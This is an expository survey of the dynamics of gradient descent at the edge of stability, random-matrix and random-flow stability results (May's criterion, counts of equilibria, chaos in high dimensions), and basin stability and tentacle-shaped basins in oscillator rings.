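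The mathematical support is weaker than the numerical support. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent at the edge follows a similar constrained path, but only under certain conditions and with a single eigenvalue at the limit. The central flow covers any number of eigenvalues, but its derivation is heuristic. Berthier derives it as the limit of gradient descent when the valley becomes very sharp compared with the slope along its floor. This derivation matches terms of equal order in ε without bounding the error, and it assumes that the motion stays within the stable region to leading order. Berthier therefore describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

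Zhu and colleagues give a full but local proof for the product of four weights. The path, recorded every second step, approaches a parabola that ends at a minimum whose sharpness is slightly below the stability limit, between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η.

### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Two models from 2026 keep the feedback loops that the central flow averages out. One of them, *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod. The iterates jump between the ends, but the rod's midpoint and length change smoothly, so differential equations can describe them. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. On a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature S, the squared half-length grows at the rate η²S²/2 − 2, which is positive exactly when S is above 2/η.

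*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the oscillation with three equations, for its centre, direction and size. The size grows in proportion to S − 2/η, as in Berthier's loop. Because the oscillation takes time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does in real training. In contrast, the central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η once it reaches that value. Edge Flow is also simpler to compute, since each step needs only two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, while the central flow needs the leading eigenvectors and the solution of a constrained matrix problem.

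Keeping the loops has improved accuracy only modestly. In Regis and Chewi's tests, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. They started all the flows after the turbulent first phase at the edge, and Marion found that Rod Flow misses the stabilisation during that phase. Edge Flow tracked gradient descent about as closely as the central flow did. In Berthier's comparison, the newer models produced loops of the right kind, but often with the wrong size or timing.

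Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct an error in the original Rod Flow, and the new version follows training through the first phase. They also derive both Rod Flow and the central flow from a function of two points that Litman introduced earlier in 2026:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting the function's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w). By symmetry, setting its derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives w = w′ − η∇L(w′). The stationary points of this function are therefore the equilibria and two-point cycles of gradient descent. Regis and Chewi show that Rod Flow averages only over the sign flips, while the central flow also averages over the feedback loops. No one has yet proved a bound on how far either model can drift from gradient descent on a general network.

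### Several eigenvalues at the limit

In most networks, more eigenvalues reach 2/η as training continues. Cohen, Damian and colleagues saw a second eigenvalue reach this value in the vision transformer about 700 steps after the first. Once more than one eigenvalue has reached it, the oscillation usually no longer settles down.

Berthier explains this by counting the directions in which the weights must oscillate. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the oscillation can settle at the size that balances progressive sharpening. With two, balance generally requires oscillation of a certain size in each of two independent directions, but at any moment the weights oscillate along a single line. A constant oscillation therefore can't balance the sharpening, so its direction or amplitude has to keep changing. In a fully connected network that Berthier trained, the fluctuations in sharpness were dying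 out until a second eigenvalue reached the limit, after which they grew and persisted.

Farid measured this regime in the transformer from the step-size experiment, a single block of width 32. Across 144 successful runs, the final sharpness was 0% to 21% above 2/η, with a median of 7%. In 26 runs examined more closely, two to six eigenvalues were above the limit at every step, and the largest was 5% to 14% above it. Yet the average curvature along the actual steps was within 0.2% of 2/η.

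A short calculation explains the exact match. Suppose one step moves the weights by d and the next moves them by −d. The two gradients are then −d/η and d/η, so the gradient changes by 2d/η over the displacement d. The average curvature along the step is therefore 2/η, whatever the largest eigenvalue is. If the step combines several directions, some can be sharper than 2/η as long as others are flatter, so a sharpness moderately above 2/η is not a reliable sign that training is about to diverge.

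### Chaos at the edge

Kalra and colleagues found a period-doubling route to chaos at the edge of stability in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. The simplest version has one weight per layer and the same loss as the catapult example, ½(uv − 1)², with sharpness u² + v² at a minimum. If uv starts between 0 and 1, training has to increase it, which makes the weights larger overall. In this model, that growth causes progressive sharpening.

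Every minimum of this loss is unstable when η is above 1. If u = v, the update is the double-well map. Near the two-point cycle, any difference between the two weights shrinks to 3 − 2η times its size each cycle, so weights that start slightly unequal become equal. The cycle then doubles its period at the same step size as on the double well.

Kalra and colleagues also found period doubling in realistic architectures trained on synthetic data. With real data, the sharpness fluctuated irregularly, with long-time correlations, and only a remnant of the doubling sequence was visible. This is probably because a real network usually has flatter regions to move into. As the step size η increases, the sharpness falls, so the product of step size and sharpness stays near 2. In the two-weight model, every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2, so a larger η pushes the system further past the threshold.

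### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

Most training estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with minibatches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and no formula based on the step size and batch size predicts its value. Larger steps and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness.

Berthier's valley suggests a reason. If we set ζ = 0 and add random noise with standard deviation q to the slope in x, then x fluctuates even when y is below the limit. Its variance is about ηq²/(y(2 − ηy)), and the term −ηx²/2 keeps pushing y down. The sharpness y stops rising when the variance reaches 2ε. With η = 0.3, ε = 0.01 and q = 0.15, this happens at y ≈ 6.5. Quartering the batch size doubles q, and y then stops at about 5.9, well below the limit of 6.67. This rough calculation treats y as constant while x fluctuates.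 Cohen, Damian and colleagues list a central flow for minibatch training as an open problem.

Momentum changes the stability limit. Polyak momentum adds β times the previous step to each new one, which raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η when β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient after applying the momentum step, has the limit (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 1.36/η for the same β. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness still rose to these limits and levelled off.

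Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, found by dividing the learning rate η by the recent root-mean-square of that weight's gradient. The stability limit therefore applies to the sharpness of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Adam also multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it to the momentum, so the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η), which is 38/η for the usual β = 0.9.

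The rescaling creates a second feedback loop. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which increases the divisor and shortens the steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues analyse this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They show that its steps adjust to the local curvature, while the oscillation also steers the weights toward flatter regions where longer steps are possible. Regis and Chewi's paper unifying the central flow and Rod Flow also extends both to Adam and to AdamW, which adds weight decay. Both extended flows followed training on small networks more closely than a flow without oscillations.

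### When training spikes or diverges

Self-stabilisation can start too late. While the sharpness is below the limit, any oscillation dies away. After the sharpness passes the limit, the oscillation has to grow again from almost nothing while the sharpness keeps rising. When the oscillation becomes large, the weights turn abruptly toward flatter regions and the loss spikes.

Marion tested two remedies in simulations of Edge Flow for a small three-layer network. Preventing the oscillation from falling below a minimum size reduced both the overshoot in sharpness and the spike. Moving the centre in several smaller steps, while leaving the limit at 2/η, suppressed the spike, and the sharpness still stabilised. The spike therefore appears to come from taking the turn in steps that are too long. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large training runs, but has not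 tested this at scale.

Training can diverge if the correction comes too late. Berthier removed the term −εx from the example, so that nothing kept x away from 0. As y rose toward the limit, x became exponentially small, and y then climbed far past the limit before the oscillation was large enough to affect it. The correction was then so strong that the run diverged.

Training can also diverge because the step is too large for the feedback to contain the oscillation. There may be no single step size above which this happens. In one of Farid's three series of runs, every run with a step size of 2.04 or more diverged. In the other two, step sizes that succeeded were interspersed with ones that diverged in the range from about 1.5 to 2.5. One run succeeded at η = 2.47, although another with the same starting weights had diverged at 1.68.

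The loss also spikes when large language models are trained. When this happened with PaLM, Google's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. Other researchers have reproduced two kinds of instability in small models: the scores that determine where a transformer directs its attention grow, or its output scores diverge. Farid lists it as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from one basin into another.

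## How adding dimensions affects equilibria and the chance of chaos

The extra directions in a neural network's loss let gradient descent move to flatter regions instead of diverging. In many other systems, each added variable also disturbs the existing ones, and enough of these disturbances can destabilise an equilibrium to which each variable would return if it were isolated from the others.

### May's criterion

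In the mid-twentieth century, most ecologists thought that diverse ecosystems recovered better from disturbances. Robert May, who later popularised the logistic map, challenged this view in 1972 with a linear model that Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015) describe in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*. If yᵢ is the displacement of species i's population from its equilibrium value, then

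dyᵢ/dt = −μyᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼyⱼ

Without interactions, every population returns to equilibrium at rate μ. The effect of species j on species i is Jᵢⱼ. Ecologists rarely know these effects, so May drew them independently at random with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a large number of species N, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if σ√N is below μ and almost certainly unstable if it is above.

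With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limit is N = 100. A typical interaction is only a tenth as strong as a population's tendency to return to equilibrium, but above this limit the interactions together overcome it.

The criterion follows from the circular law. As N grows, the eigenvalues of J spread evenly over a disc of radius σ√N centred on zero in the complex plane. The term −μyᵢ shifts this disc to the left by μ, so the equilibrium is stable if the whole shifted disc lies in the left half-plane. We can see where √N comes from by multiplying J by a fixed vector of length 1. Each of the N components of the result is a random sum with standard deviation σ, so the result has a length of about σ√N.

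In the example, the disc's radius is 0.71 at N = 50, and every disturbance eventually decays. At N = 200, the radius is 1.41 and about 9% of the disc lies in the unstable half-plane, so about 18 of the 200 eigenvalues are unstable.

Transient growth is also possible because J is not symmetric. It depends on the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J, which is about σ√(2N). In the example, this eigenvalue exceeds μ when N is above 50, so between 50 and 100 species the equilibrium is stable but can temporarily amplify a disturbance.

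The number of variables affects stability only through the combined strength of their interactions. If only a fraction C of the entries of J are non-zero, the condition becomes σ√(CN) < μ, so with C = 0.1 the limit in the example rises to 1,000 species. If each interaction weakens in proportion to 1/√N as species are added, the system never reaches the limit.

### When interactions are not random

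Ecologists' main objection is that real species do not interact at random. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko note that the debate about diversity and stability is not fully settled, and that May's result led ecologists to look for the features that keep real ecosystems stable.

One such feature is a correlation between the effects that two species have on each other. If Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ have correlation τ, the disc becomes an ellipse that extends σ√N(1 + τ) from its centre along the real axis. A predator benefits from its prey and harms it, so food webs with many such pairs have a negative τ. With τ = −0.5, the limit in the example rises from 100 species to 400. With τ = 1, where the two species in each pair affect each other equally, it falls to 25.

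The average interaction also affects stability. Albers and Sprott, in *Probability of local bifurcation type from a fixed point*, added the same constant to every entry of a random matrix. This produced one real eigenvalue of about N times the constant and left the others spread over the disc. Suppose species in the example help each other by 0.02 on average. With 60 species, this eigenvalue is about 1.2, so the equilibrium is unstable even though May's criterion allows 100 species. If they harm each other by 0.02 on average, the extra eigenvalue is negative and does not destabilise the equilibrium.

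May's criterion therefore applies to systems assembled at random. A large ecosystem or engineered network can still be stable if extinction or design has removed the combinations that would destabilise it.

### From one equilibrium to exponentially many

A linear model cannot show where the system goes after it leaves an unstable equilibrium. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko therefore studied the nonlinear flow

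dx/dt = −μx + f(x)

where f is a smooth random function that couples all N variables and has the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. They counted its equilibria. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2021), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, then worked out how many of these are stable.

The model has two parameters. The first, m = μ/(σ√N), is the ratio of relaxation to interaction strength, so May's criterion is m > 1. The second, τ, is the share of the interactions' variance that comes from the gradient of a random function. The rest comes from a rotational part, which is not the gradient of any function. When τ = 1, the system is a gradient flow on a random loss. The parameter τ is also the correlation between Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ, as in the ellipse, but here it cannot be negative.

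The average number of equilibria equals the average of |det(J − μI)|/μᴺ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of f. Without interactions, J is zero and the formula gives one equilibrium. For τ = 0, the circular law applies, and the eigenvalues of J fill a disc that widens as the interactions become stronger. The logarithm of the ratio is the sum of ln|1 − z/μ| over these eigenvalues z. As long as the disc does not reach μ, the terms average to zero, so the number of equilibria stays near one. Once the disc contains μ, their average is positive and the sum grows in proportion to N.

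For any τ and any m below 1, the average number of equilibria therefore grows exponentially, as e^(NΣ) times a factor that depends on τ, with

Σ = (m² − 1)/2 − ln m

For m = 0.5, Σ is about 0.318, so a system with N = 100 has about e³² equilibria, or roughly 10¹⁴. The sharp rise in their number is a phase transition, because it occurs over a range of m with a width of order 1/√N.

The average number of stable equilibria has a smaller exponent:

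Σ_st = Σ − (1 + τ)(1 − m)²/(2τ)

The subtracted term measures how unlikely it is that all the eigenvalues at an equilibrium lie far enough to the left for it to be stable. The gradient part of the interactions can shift all the eigenvalues together, which makes stability more likely. As τ approaches 0, the subtracted term grows without bound and stable equilibria disappear.

For m = 0.5 and N = 100, a pure gradient system has about 10¹⁴ equilibria, of which about e⁷, or roughly 1,000, are stable on average. At τ = 0.5, Σ_st is about −0.057, so the average number of stable equilibria is about e⁻⁶, or 0.003, and such a system typically has none.

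| Region | Condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute stability | m > 1 | typically one, which is stable |
| Absolute instability | m < 1 and τ below τ₀(m) | exponentially many on average, but typically none is stable |
| Relative instability | m < 1 and τ above τ₀(m) | exponentially many stable ones on average, but far more unstable ones |

The boundary τ₀(m), where Σ_st is zero, is about 0.65 at m = 0.5 and approaches 1 as m approaches 1. As its interactions strengthen, any system with a rotational part therefore enters absolute instability first. A pure gradient system does not enter this region, because its loss rises in every direction far from the origin, so it must have a lowest point.

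Adding variables can also bring stable equilibria back. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, so that m falls as N increases. The system typically has one stable equilibrium up to about N = 25. From there to about N = 250, the average number of stable equilibria is below one. By N = 300, it is on the order of a thousand. Stable equilibria are still an exponentially small share of all equilibria, and they may attract few trajectories.

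Most of the unstable equilibria attract nearby trajectories in most directions. At m = 0.5, a typical one is unstable in about 20 out of 100 directions, and at m = 0.9 in only about two. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that trajectories may stay near such equilibria for a long time, as gradient descent can near saddle points.

### What the averages leave open

These counts are annealed averages. To estimate the chance that an equilibrium is stable, Ben Arous and colleagues average the number of stable equilibria over all random systems, average the total number separately, and divide the first average by the second. The quenched alternative, taking the ratio for each system and then averaging the ratios, is much harder to calculate.

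An annealed average can be far from the typical value because a few unusual systems can dominate it. If one system in a thousand had a million equilibria and the others had one each, the average would be about 1,001.

A low average number of stable equilibria is more informative about the typical system than a high one. At τ = 0.5 the average is 0.003, and each system with any stable equilibria adds at least one to the count, so at most 0.3% of systems have any. Having none is therefore typical. An average of 1,000 at τ = 1 does not show that most gradient systems have close to 1,000 minima. For some random landscapes, the average (annealed) count of minima is known to differ from the typical (quenched) count.

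The formula for stable equilibria is also less well established than the formula for all equilibria, because when τ is below 1 its derivation depends on an unproved conjecture about how rarely all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix lie to the left of a given line.

### Why a chaotic flow needs three dimensions

If a system has no stable equilibrium and its trajectories stay bounded, almost all of them must keep moving. We cannot tell from the equilibrium counts whether these trajectories cycle or become chaotic. Ben Arous and colleagues note that earlier work on random networks suggests chaos, but that stable cycles remain possible.

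The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in smooth flows in the plane. If a bounded trajectory of such a flow does not come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, it is a cycle or spirals toward a cycle.

The proof uses the fact that trajectories cannot cross. We draw a short line across the flow and follow a trajectory from one crossing of the line to the next. The path between the two crossings and the piece of line joining them form a closed loop. The trajectory cannot cross its own path, and the flow passes through the piece of line in only one direction, so the trajectory cannot return to the side of the loop it came from. Its next crossing therefore lies farther along the line in the same direction. The crossings converge to a single point, and the trajectory through that point is a cycle.

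This argument fails in three dimensions because a loop no longer separates an inside from an outside. Trajectories can pass over and under one another, so they can stretch apart and fold back together without crossing. The theorem does not apply to maps, even in the plane, because their iterates can jump across a loop.

A flow in three dimensions can be chaotic but need not be. Gradient flow is not chaotic in any number of dimensions, because the loss falls along every trajectory. The chance of chaos therefore depends on which flows we sample as well as on their dimension.

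### How often random flows are chaotic

Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, modelled the evolution of a species with d traits by the flow

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³

The first two terms describe how the traits interact, and the cubic term keeps their values bounded. If the traits do not interact, each settles at an equilibrium. For each dimension d, Ispolatov and Doebeli drew 50 sets of coefficients from a bell curve and usually ran each set from four random starting points. They counted a run as chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent was above 0.1. Chaos became noticeable at about d = 15, was the most common outcome from about d = 35, and occurred in essentially all runs above d = 75.

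Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (2014) and added two flows with cubic interactions and stronger damping. They ran each of these with 50 to 100 sets of coefficients per dimension, using one starting point per set. In all three flows, the probability of chaos rose from a reported 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ at d = 3 to nearly 1 at about d = 50. At most a quarter of the runs ended in cycles, and this share vanished in high dimensions.

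Stronger total interaction does not seem to explain why chaos becomes more likely as dimensions are added, although it does explain the instability in May's model. Adding variables adds terms to each sum, which strengthens the total interaction. But in the 2013 flow, measuring x in units of d and time in units of 1/d² removes this effect from the quadratic and cubic terms, and a change of units cannot make a flow chaotic. Ispolatov and Doebeli also report that the results hold when they rescale the coefficients to keep the total strength constant.

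From about d = 15, most chaotic trajectories wander through the whole available region. The chaos can still be hard to notice at first, because only a small fraction of the Lyapunov exponents are positive. In one run with d = 150, two trajectories that started 0.001 apart looked identical on a plot of two dimensions for a long time before separating.

The same transition does not occur in every high-dimensional nonlinear dissipative system, although Ispolatov and colleagues suggest that it does. If bᵢⱼ = bⱼᵢ and aᵢⱼₖ has the same value for every ordering of its indices, the 2013 flow is gradient flow on a loss with terms up to the fourth power, so it has no chaos in any dimension. Independent random coefficients have zero probability of satisfying these equalities, so the simulations could not include a gradient flow.

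### Why the explanatory formula fails

Ispolatov and colleagues also proposed a formula for the probability of chaos:

P = (1 − pᵈ)^(kd)

Here p is the probability that an eigenvalue at an equilibrium has a negative real part, and k is the highest power in the flow. If the d eigenvalues are independent, an equilibrium is stable with probability pᵈ. The formula assumes that there are kd equilibria and that the system is chaotic if all of them are unstable. For the 2013 flow, k is 3 and p is about 0.85. The formula gives a probability of chaos of about 0.70 at d = 35, and the whole curve fits the simulations reasonably well.

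The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with dimension. By Bézout's theorem, d polynomial equations of degree k in d variables can have up to kᵈ isolated solutions. For example, the equations x³ = x and y³ = y have nine real solutions, because each of the three values of x can occur with each of the three values of y.

With kᵈ in the exponent, the formula would no longer fit the simulations. At d = 35, 3³⁵ (about 5 × 10¹⁶) equilibria would give a probability of chaos that is practically zero. There may be far fewer equilibria than kᵈ, because only real solutions count. But if their number grows faster than about 1.18ᵈ, the formula still predicts that chaos disappears in high dimensions, which is the opposite of what happened in the simulations.

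The assumption of independence is also wrong, and this error can work in the other direction. Eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, which makes it harder for all of them to crowd into one part of the disc. Ben Arous and colleagues give the probability that all N eigenvalues lie to the left of a line through the disc as roughly e^(−cN²) for some constant c, whereas independent eigenvalues would give e^(−cN). Repulsion therefore makes stable equilibria rarer than the formula implies, unless another part of the Jacobian, such as the damping, shifts all the eigenvalues together.

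Even a correct count of stable equilibria would not give the probability of chaos, because a system with no stable equilibria can still have a stable cycle, and a chaotic attractor can exist alongside a stable equilibrium.

The published version, *Chaos in high-dimensional dissipative dynamical systems* (Ispolatov, Madhok and colleagues, 2015), keeps both assumptions. The evidence for the result therefore comes from the simulations. The formula fits well but does not explain the result. There are enough runs to show that chaos goes from rare to almost universal in these flows as dimension increases.

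The figure of 10⁻⁵ for d = 3 has much weaker support. The described simulations used at most 200 runs per dimension, too few to measure such a small probability, and Ispolatov and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the figure. Their formula gives values between about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the three flows at d = 3, so the figure may come from there.

### How high-dimensional maps lose stability

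Chaos also becomes more common with dimension in random maps. Albers, Sprott and Dechert (1998), in *Routes to Chaos in Neural Networks with Random Weights*, studied networks that compute each new output from their last d outputs:

xₜ = Σᵢ βᵢ tanh(s(wᵢ₀ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxₜ₋ⱼ))

The weights are random and stay fixed, so these networks are not learning. The state is the list of the last d outputs, and s scales the weights inside the tanh function. When s is small, the network is nearly linear and settles at an equilibrium. When s is very large, each tanh is almost always close to 1 or −1, so the network behaves like a machine with finitely many states and eventually repeats itself. Between these extremes, the proportion of chaotic networks approached 1 as d increased.

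The equilibrium loses stability when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches the unit circle. This can happen in three ways, two of which involve a real eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 gives a flip bifurcation, the first step of period doubling. An eigenvalue of 1 typically gives a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and disappear.

If a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches the unit circle, a Hopf bifurcation occurs, also called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation for maps. Displacements then rotate as they grow, and the state typically begins to circle the old equilibrium. If the average rotation per step is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the motion is quasiperiodic. It never repeats exactly, but nearby trajectories do not separate exponentially, so it is not chaotic.

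In networks with 16 tanh units, about 40% of first bifurcations were Hopf bifurcations at d = 2, and almost all were at high d. The rest were split about equally between flip and saddle-node bifurcations. The circular law suggests that Hopf bifurcations are more common at high d because the eigenvalue farthest from zero is usually complex. An N × N matrix of independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero has on average only about √(2N/π) real eigenvalues, or about 25 out of 1,000.

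This argument depends on how we choose the matrix. For random 64 × 64 matrices whose entries have standard deviation 1, Albers and Sprott found that a mean entry above about 0.13 always made the largest eigenvalue real. They also tested matrices with the form a Jacobian has when the state is a list of past outputs. With normally distributed coefficients, the Hopf share levelled off at about 58%, because many real eigenvalues gather near 1 and −1. The networks' Jacobians have the same form, but their coefficients are distributed differently, and their Hopf share still approached 100%.

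Gradient descent has a symmetric Jacobian in any number of dimensions, so an equilibrium cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation. As the step size grows, a strict minimum instead loses stability when an eigenvalue reaches −1. With Polyak momentum, complex eigenvalues do occur near a minimum, but their magnitude is √β, where β is the momentum coefficient. This is below 1, so the minimum again loses stability when an eigenvalue reaches −1. When players learn against each other, their joint Jacobian need not be symmetric, so a Hopf bifurcation is not ruled out.

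### The quasiperiodic route to chaos

After the first bifurcation, high-dimensional networks usually reach chaos through quasiperiodic motion instead of the period-doubling cascade seen on the double well. Albers and Sprott's *Routes to chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems* describes one typical network with 32 tanh units and d = 64, from a set of about 500.

The equilibrium became unstable at s = 0.0135, and the state began to move around a closed curve. At about s = 0.0275, a second independent rotation appeared, so the state moved over the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape. At about s = 0.0467, the motion returned to a single, strongly kinked curve, which appeared to double at about s = 0.0512. The motion then became a long-period cycle, and chaos began at about s = 0.053.

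This sequence bears on how fluids become turbulent. Landau and Hopf proposed that a fluid becomes turbulent by adding one independent rotation after another. Ruelle and Takens argued that a long sequence of this kind is unlikely, because small changes to a flow with only a few independent rotations can produce chaos. Albers and Sprott found no more than two independent rotations before chaos in their maps, which favours Ruelle and Takens's argument.

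The evidence after the first bifurcation is mostly visual. Computed Lyapunov exponents converge very slowly when their true value is zero, so Albers and Sprott had to classify the motion partly from plots. They also had too few networks with d = 128 or more to draw firm conclusions about networks of that size.

### Fewer periodic windows

Periodic windows, the stretches of stable cycles that interrupt the chaos on the double well, become rarer in high-dimensional networks. In *Persistent Chaos in High Dimensions*, Albers, Sprott and Crutchfield varied s from 1 to 4 in 700 networks for each dimension from 8 to 128. The average number of windows, including quasiperiodic ones, fell roughly as d⁻², and the share of networks with any window fell roughly as d^(−1.3). Doubling the dimension therefore cut the average number of windows to about a quarter, and the share of networks with any to about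 40%, of their previous values.

They also changed all the weights in each network 100 times, by about one part in a thousand each time. The probability of periodic behaviour again fell roughly as d⁻². The few windows that remained in high dimensions were wide, and above d = 64 they covered most of the range of s.

The number of positive Lyapunov exponents may explain why chaos in high-dimensional networks can survive small changes in the weights. A one-dimensional map has only one exponent, so chaos ends as soon as that exponent becomes negative. The networks had up to about d/4 positive exponents, or about 16 at d = 64. A small change in the weights often turned one of them negative, but chaos ends only when none is positive.

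The chaos is therefore persistent, even though each trajectory remains unpredictable. An engineer who wants to remove it is unlikely to succeed by slightly adjusting a parameter. Albers and colleagues put the start of this regime at about d = 30 in their networks.

They expect the same behaviour in typical high-dimensional nonlinear systems, because networks of this kind can approximate almost any smooth map. But being able to approximate a map does not make random weights likely to produce it. These networks can also approximate gradient descent with small steps, which is not chaotic, yet random weights would almost never produce it. The 1998 paper states more cautiously that its results do not extend to the whole space of dynamical systems.

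Comparing networks at the same s also confounds dimension with interaction strength. Each tanh unit sums d weighted inputs, so its total input tends to grow with d, which makes the equilibrium unstable at a smaller s in higher dimensions. Some of the increase in chaos at a fixed s may therefore have the same cause as the instability in May's model.

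## Which attractor is reached: basins in many dimensions

Gradient flow is never chaotic, but if the loss has many minima, it can still be hard to predict which one a trajectory reaches. A convergence proof shows only that the trajectory settles somewhere, and the linear stability test does not measure the size of each minimum's basin.

### Basin stability

A simple model of the Amazon rainforest shows how linear stability and basin size can come apart. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, let C be the share of land covered by forest. Above a critical cover, trees keep the climate wet enough to regrow, and C follows

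dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. Below the critical cover only the term −xC remains, and the forest dies out. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest equilibrium is at C = 0.8, and small displacements from it decay as e^(−0.8t).

If the climate becomes drier and the critical cover rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the forest's basin shrinks from 80% of all possible values of C to 30%, and felling just over an eighth of the forest is enough to destroy it. The decay rate is still 0.8 because the equation near the equilibrium has not changed, so measuring only how quickly the forest recovers from small disturbances would not reveal the increased risk.

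Menck and colleagues therefore propose measuring the basin directly by its basin stability, the share of random starting states that reach the attractor. To estimate this share, we draw T starting states from a chosen region, simulate each one and count how many reach the attractor. If the true share is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), so 500 runs give a standard error of at most about two percentage points. This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, although each run takes longer in a larger system.

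Linear stability and basin stability can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators. They started from a ring in which each oscillator is linked to its nearest neighbours, then rewired some links at random. More rewiring widened the range of coupling strengths at which the synchronised state is linearly stable, but the average basin stability of that state fell exponentially.

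Basin stability depends on the region we draw the starting states from, and it misses attractors with very small basins. Complicated basins also cause problems for the simulations, and *Potentials and limits to basin stability estimation* (2017) examines several cases. In a riddled basin, for example, every point has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny numerical error can change which attractor a run reaches. Wagemakers notes that even the periodically pushed pendulum has a riddled basin at some settings.

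### A ring with many attractors

Random sampling gives the size of a basin but not its shape. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied the shape in a ring of n identical oscillators, where each phase θᵢ is pulled toward the phases of its two neighbours:

dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The ring of oscillators follows gradient flow on the energy −Σ cos(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ), so it cannot cycle or become chaotic. Its many attractors are twisted states, in which the phase advances by the same amount from each oscillator to the next and completes q full turns around the ring. The winding number q is 0 when all the oscillators are in phase. A twisted state is stable when |q| is below n/4, where n is the number of oscillators.

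Earlier researchers had disagreed about how quickly the basins of these states shrink as |q| grows. Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan sampled random starting states in 2006 and found that basin size falls as e^(−kq²) for some constant k. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod instead calculated the distance from each twisted state to the nearest saddle point on the edge of its basin. Treating the basin as a hypercube of that size, they concluded that its volume falls as e^(−4|q|).

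Zhang and Strogatz tested the hypercube assumption on a ring of 83 oscillators. They measured how far each twisted state was from the first edge of its basin in 1,000 random directions. They also measured how far random starting states were from the attractors they eventually reached. The distances from random starting states were much larger, and the two sets barely overlapped, so most of each basin lies beyond the edge that a local search finds. Hypercubes based on the local search would together fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, although the real basins fill all of it.

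This happens because a straight line from the attractor leaves the basin and re-enters it, often several times. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basin to an octopus. The head is a compact region around the attractor, but nearly all the volume is in long, thin tentacles that wind through the rest of the space between the tentacles of other basins. Their sampling confirmed the e^(−kq²) law.

They also give a reason to expect tentacles elsewhere. Suppose every basin fits inside a box whose sides are nine-tenths as long as those of the state space. In 100 dimensions, filling the space would take at least (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰ boxes, or more than 37,000. A ring of 100 oscillators has only 49 stable twisted states, so some basins must stretch across the space.

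This argument requires that the number of attractors grow more slowly than exponentially with dimension, which may not be true of random gradient systems with strong interactions. Basins can also stretch across the space without having tentacles, as happens when there is only one attractor. Zhang and Strogatz's claim that tentacles are typical is therefore a prediction.

### A proof for a modified ring

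The first proof that basins have this shape came in April 2026. In *The Tentacles Landscape*, Groisman (2026) replaces the sine in the ring's equation with a function f that is odd, repeats every 2π and increases from −π to π, whereas the sine increases only between −π/2 and π/2. The simplest choice is f(x) = x between −π and π, with a jump from π back to −π.

The proof follows the phase differences between neighbours, ηᵢ = θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ, each taken between −π and π. They obey

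dηᵢ/dt = f(ηᵢ₊₁) − 2f(ηᵢ) + f(ηᵢ₋₁)

If some ηᵢ were about to reach π, f(ηᵢ) would be at its maximum, so the right-hand side could not be positive. Groisman uses this to show that no difference ever crosses π or −π. The terms on the right cancel when added around the ring, so the sum of the differences stays constant. This sum is 2π times the winding number, so the winding number never changes. For each winding number, the energy has exactly one minimum, the twisted state, and the flow must converge to it.

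The basin of each twisted state therefore consists of all starting states with the same winding number, apart from a set of zero volume. This turns a question about dynamics into one about probability. For a random start, the winding number is approximately a sum of n independent random numbers, each spread evenly between −½ and ½. The variance of each is 1/12, so the sum follows a bell curve with variance n/12. For large n, the share of the state space in the basin of winding number q is approximately

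√(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n)

With n = 100, the q = 0 state has the largest basin, about 14% of the state space. The basin for q = 10 is about 400 times smaller. There are 99 stable twisted states, but about 94% of random starts reach one of the 11 with q between −5 and 5.

Linear stability analysis shows none of this. With f(x) = x, the differences follow the same linear equation near every twisted state, so all 99 states have identical eigenvalues.

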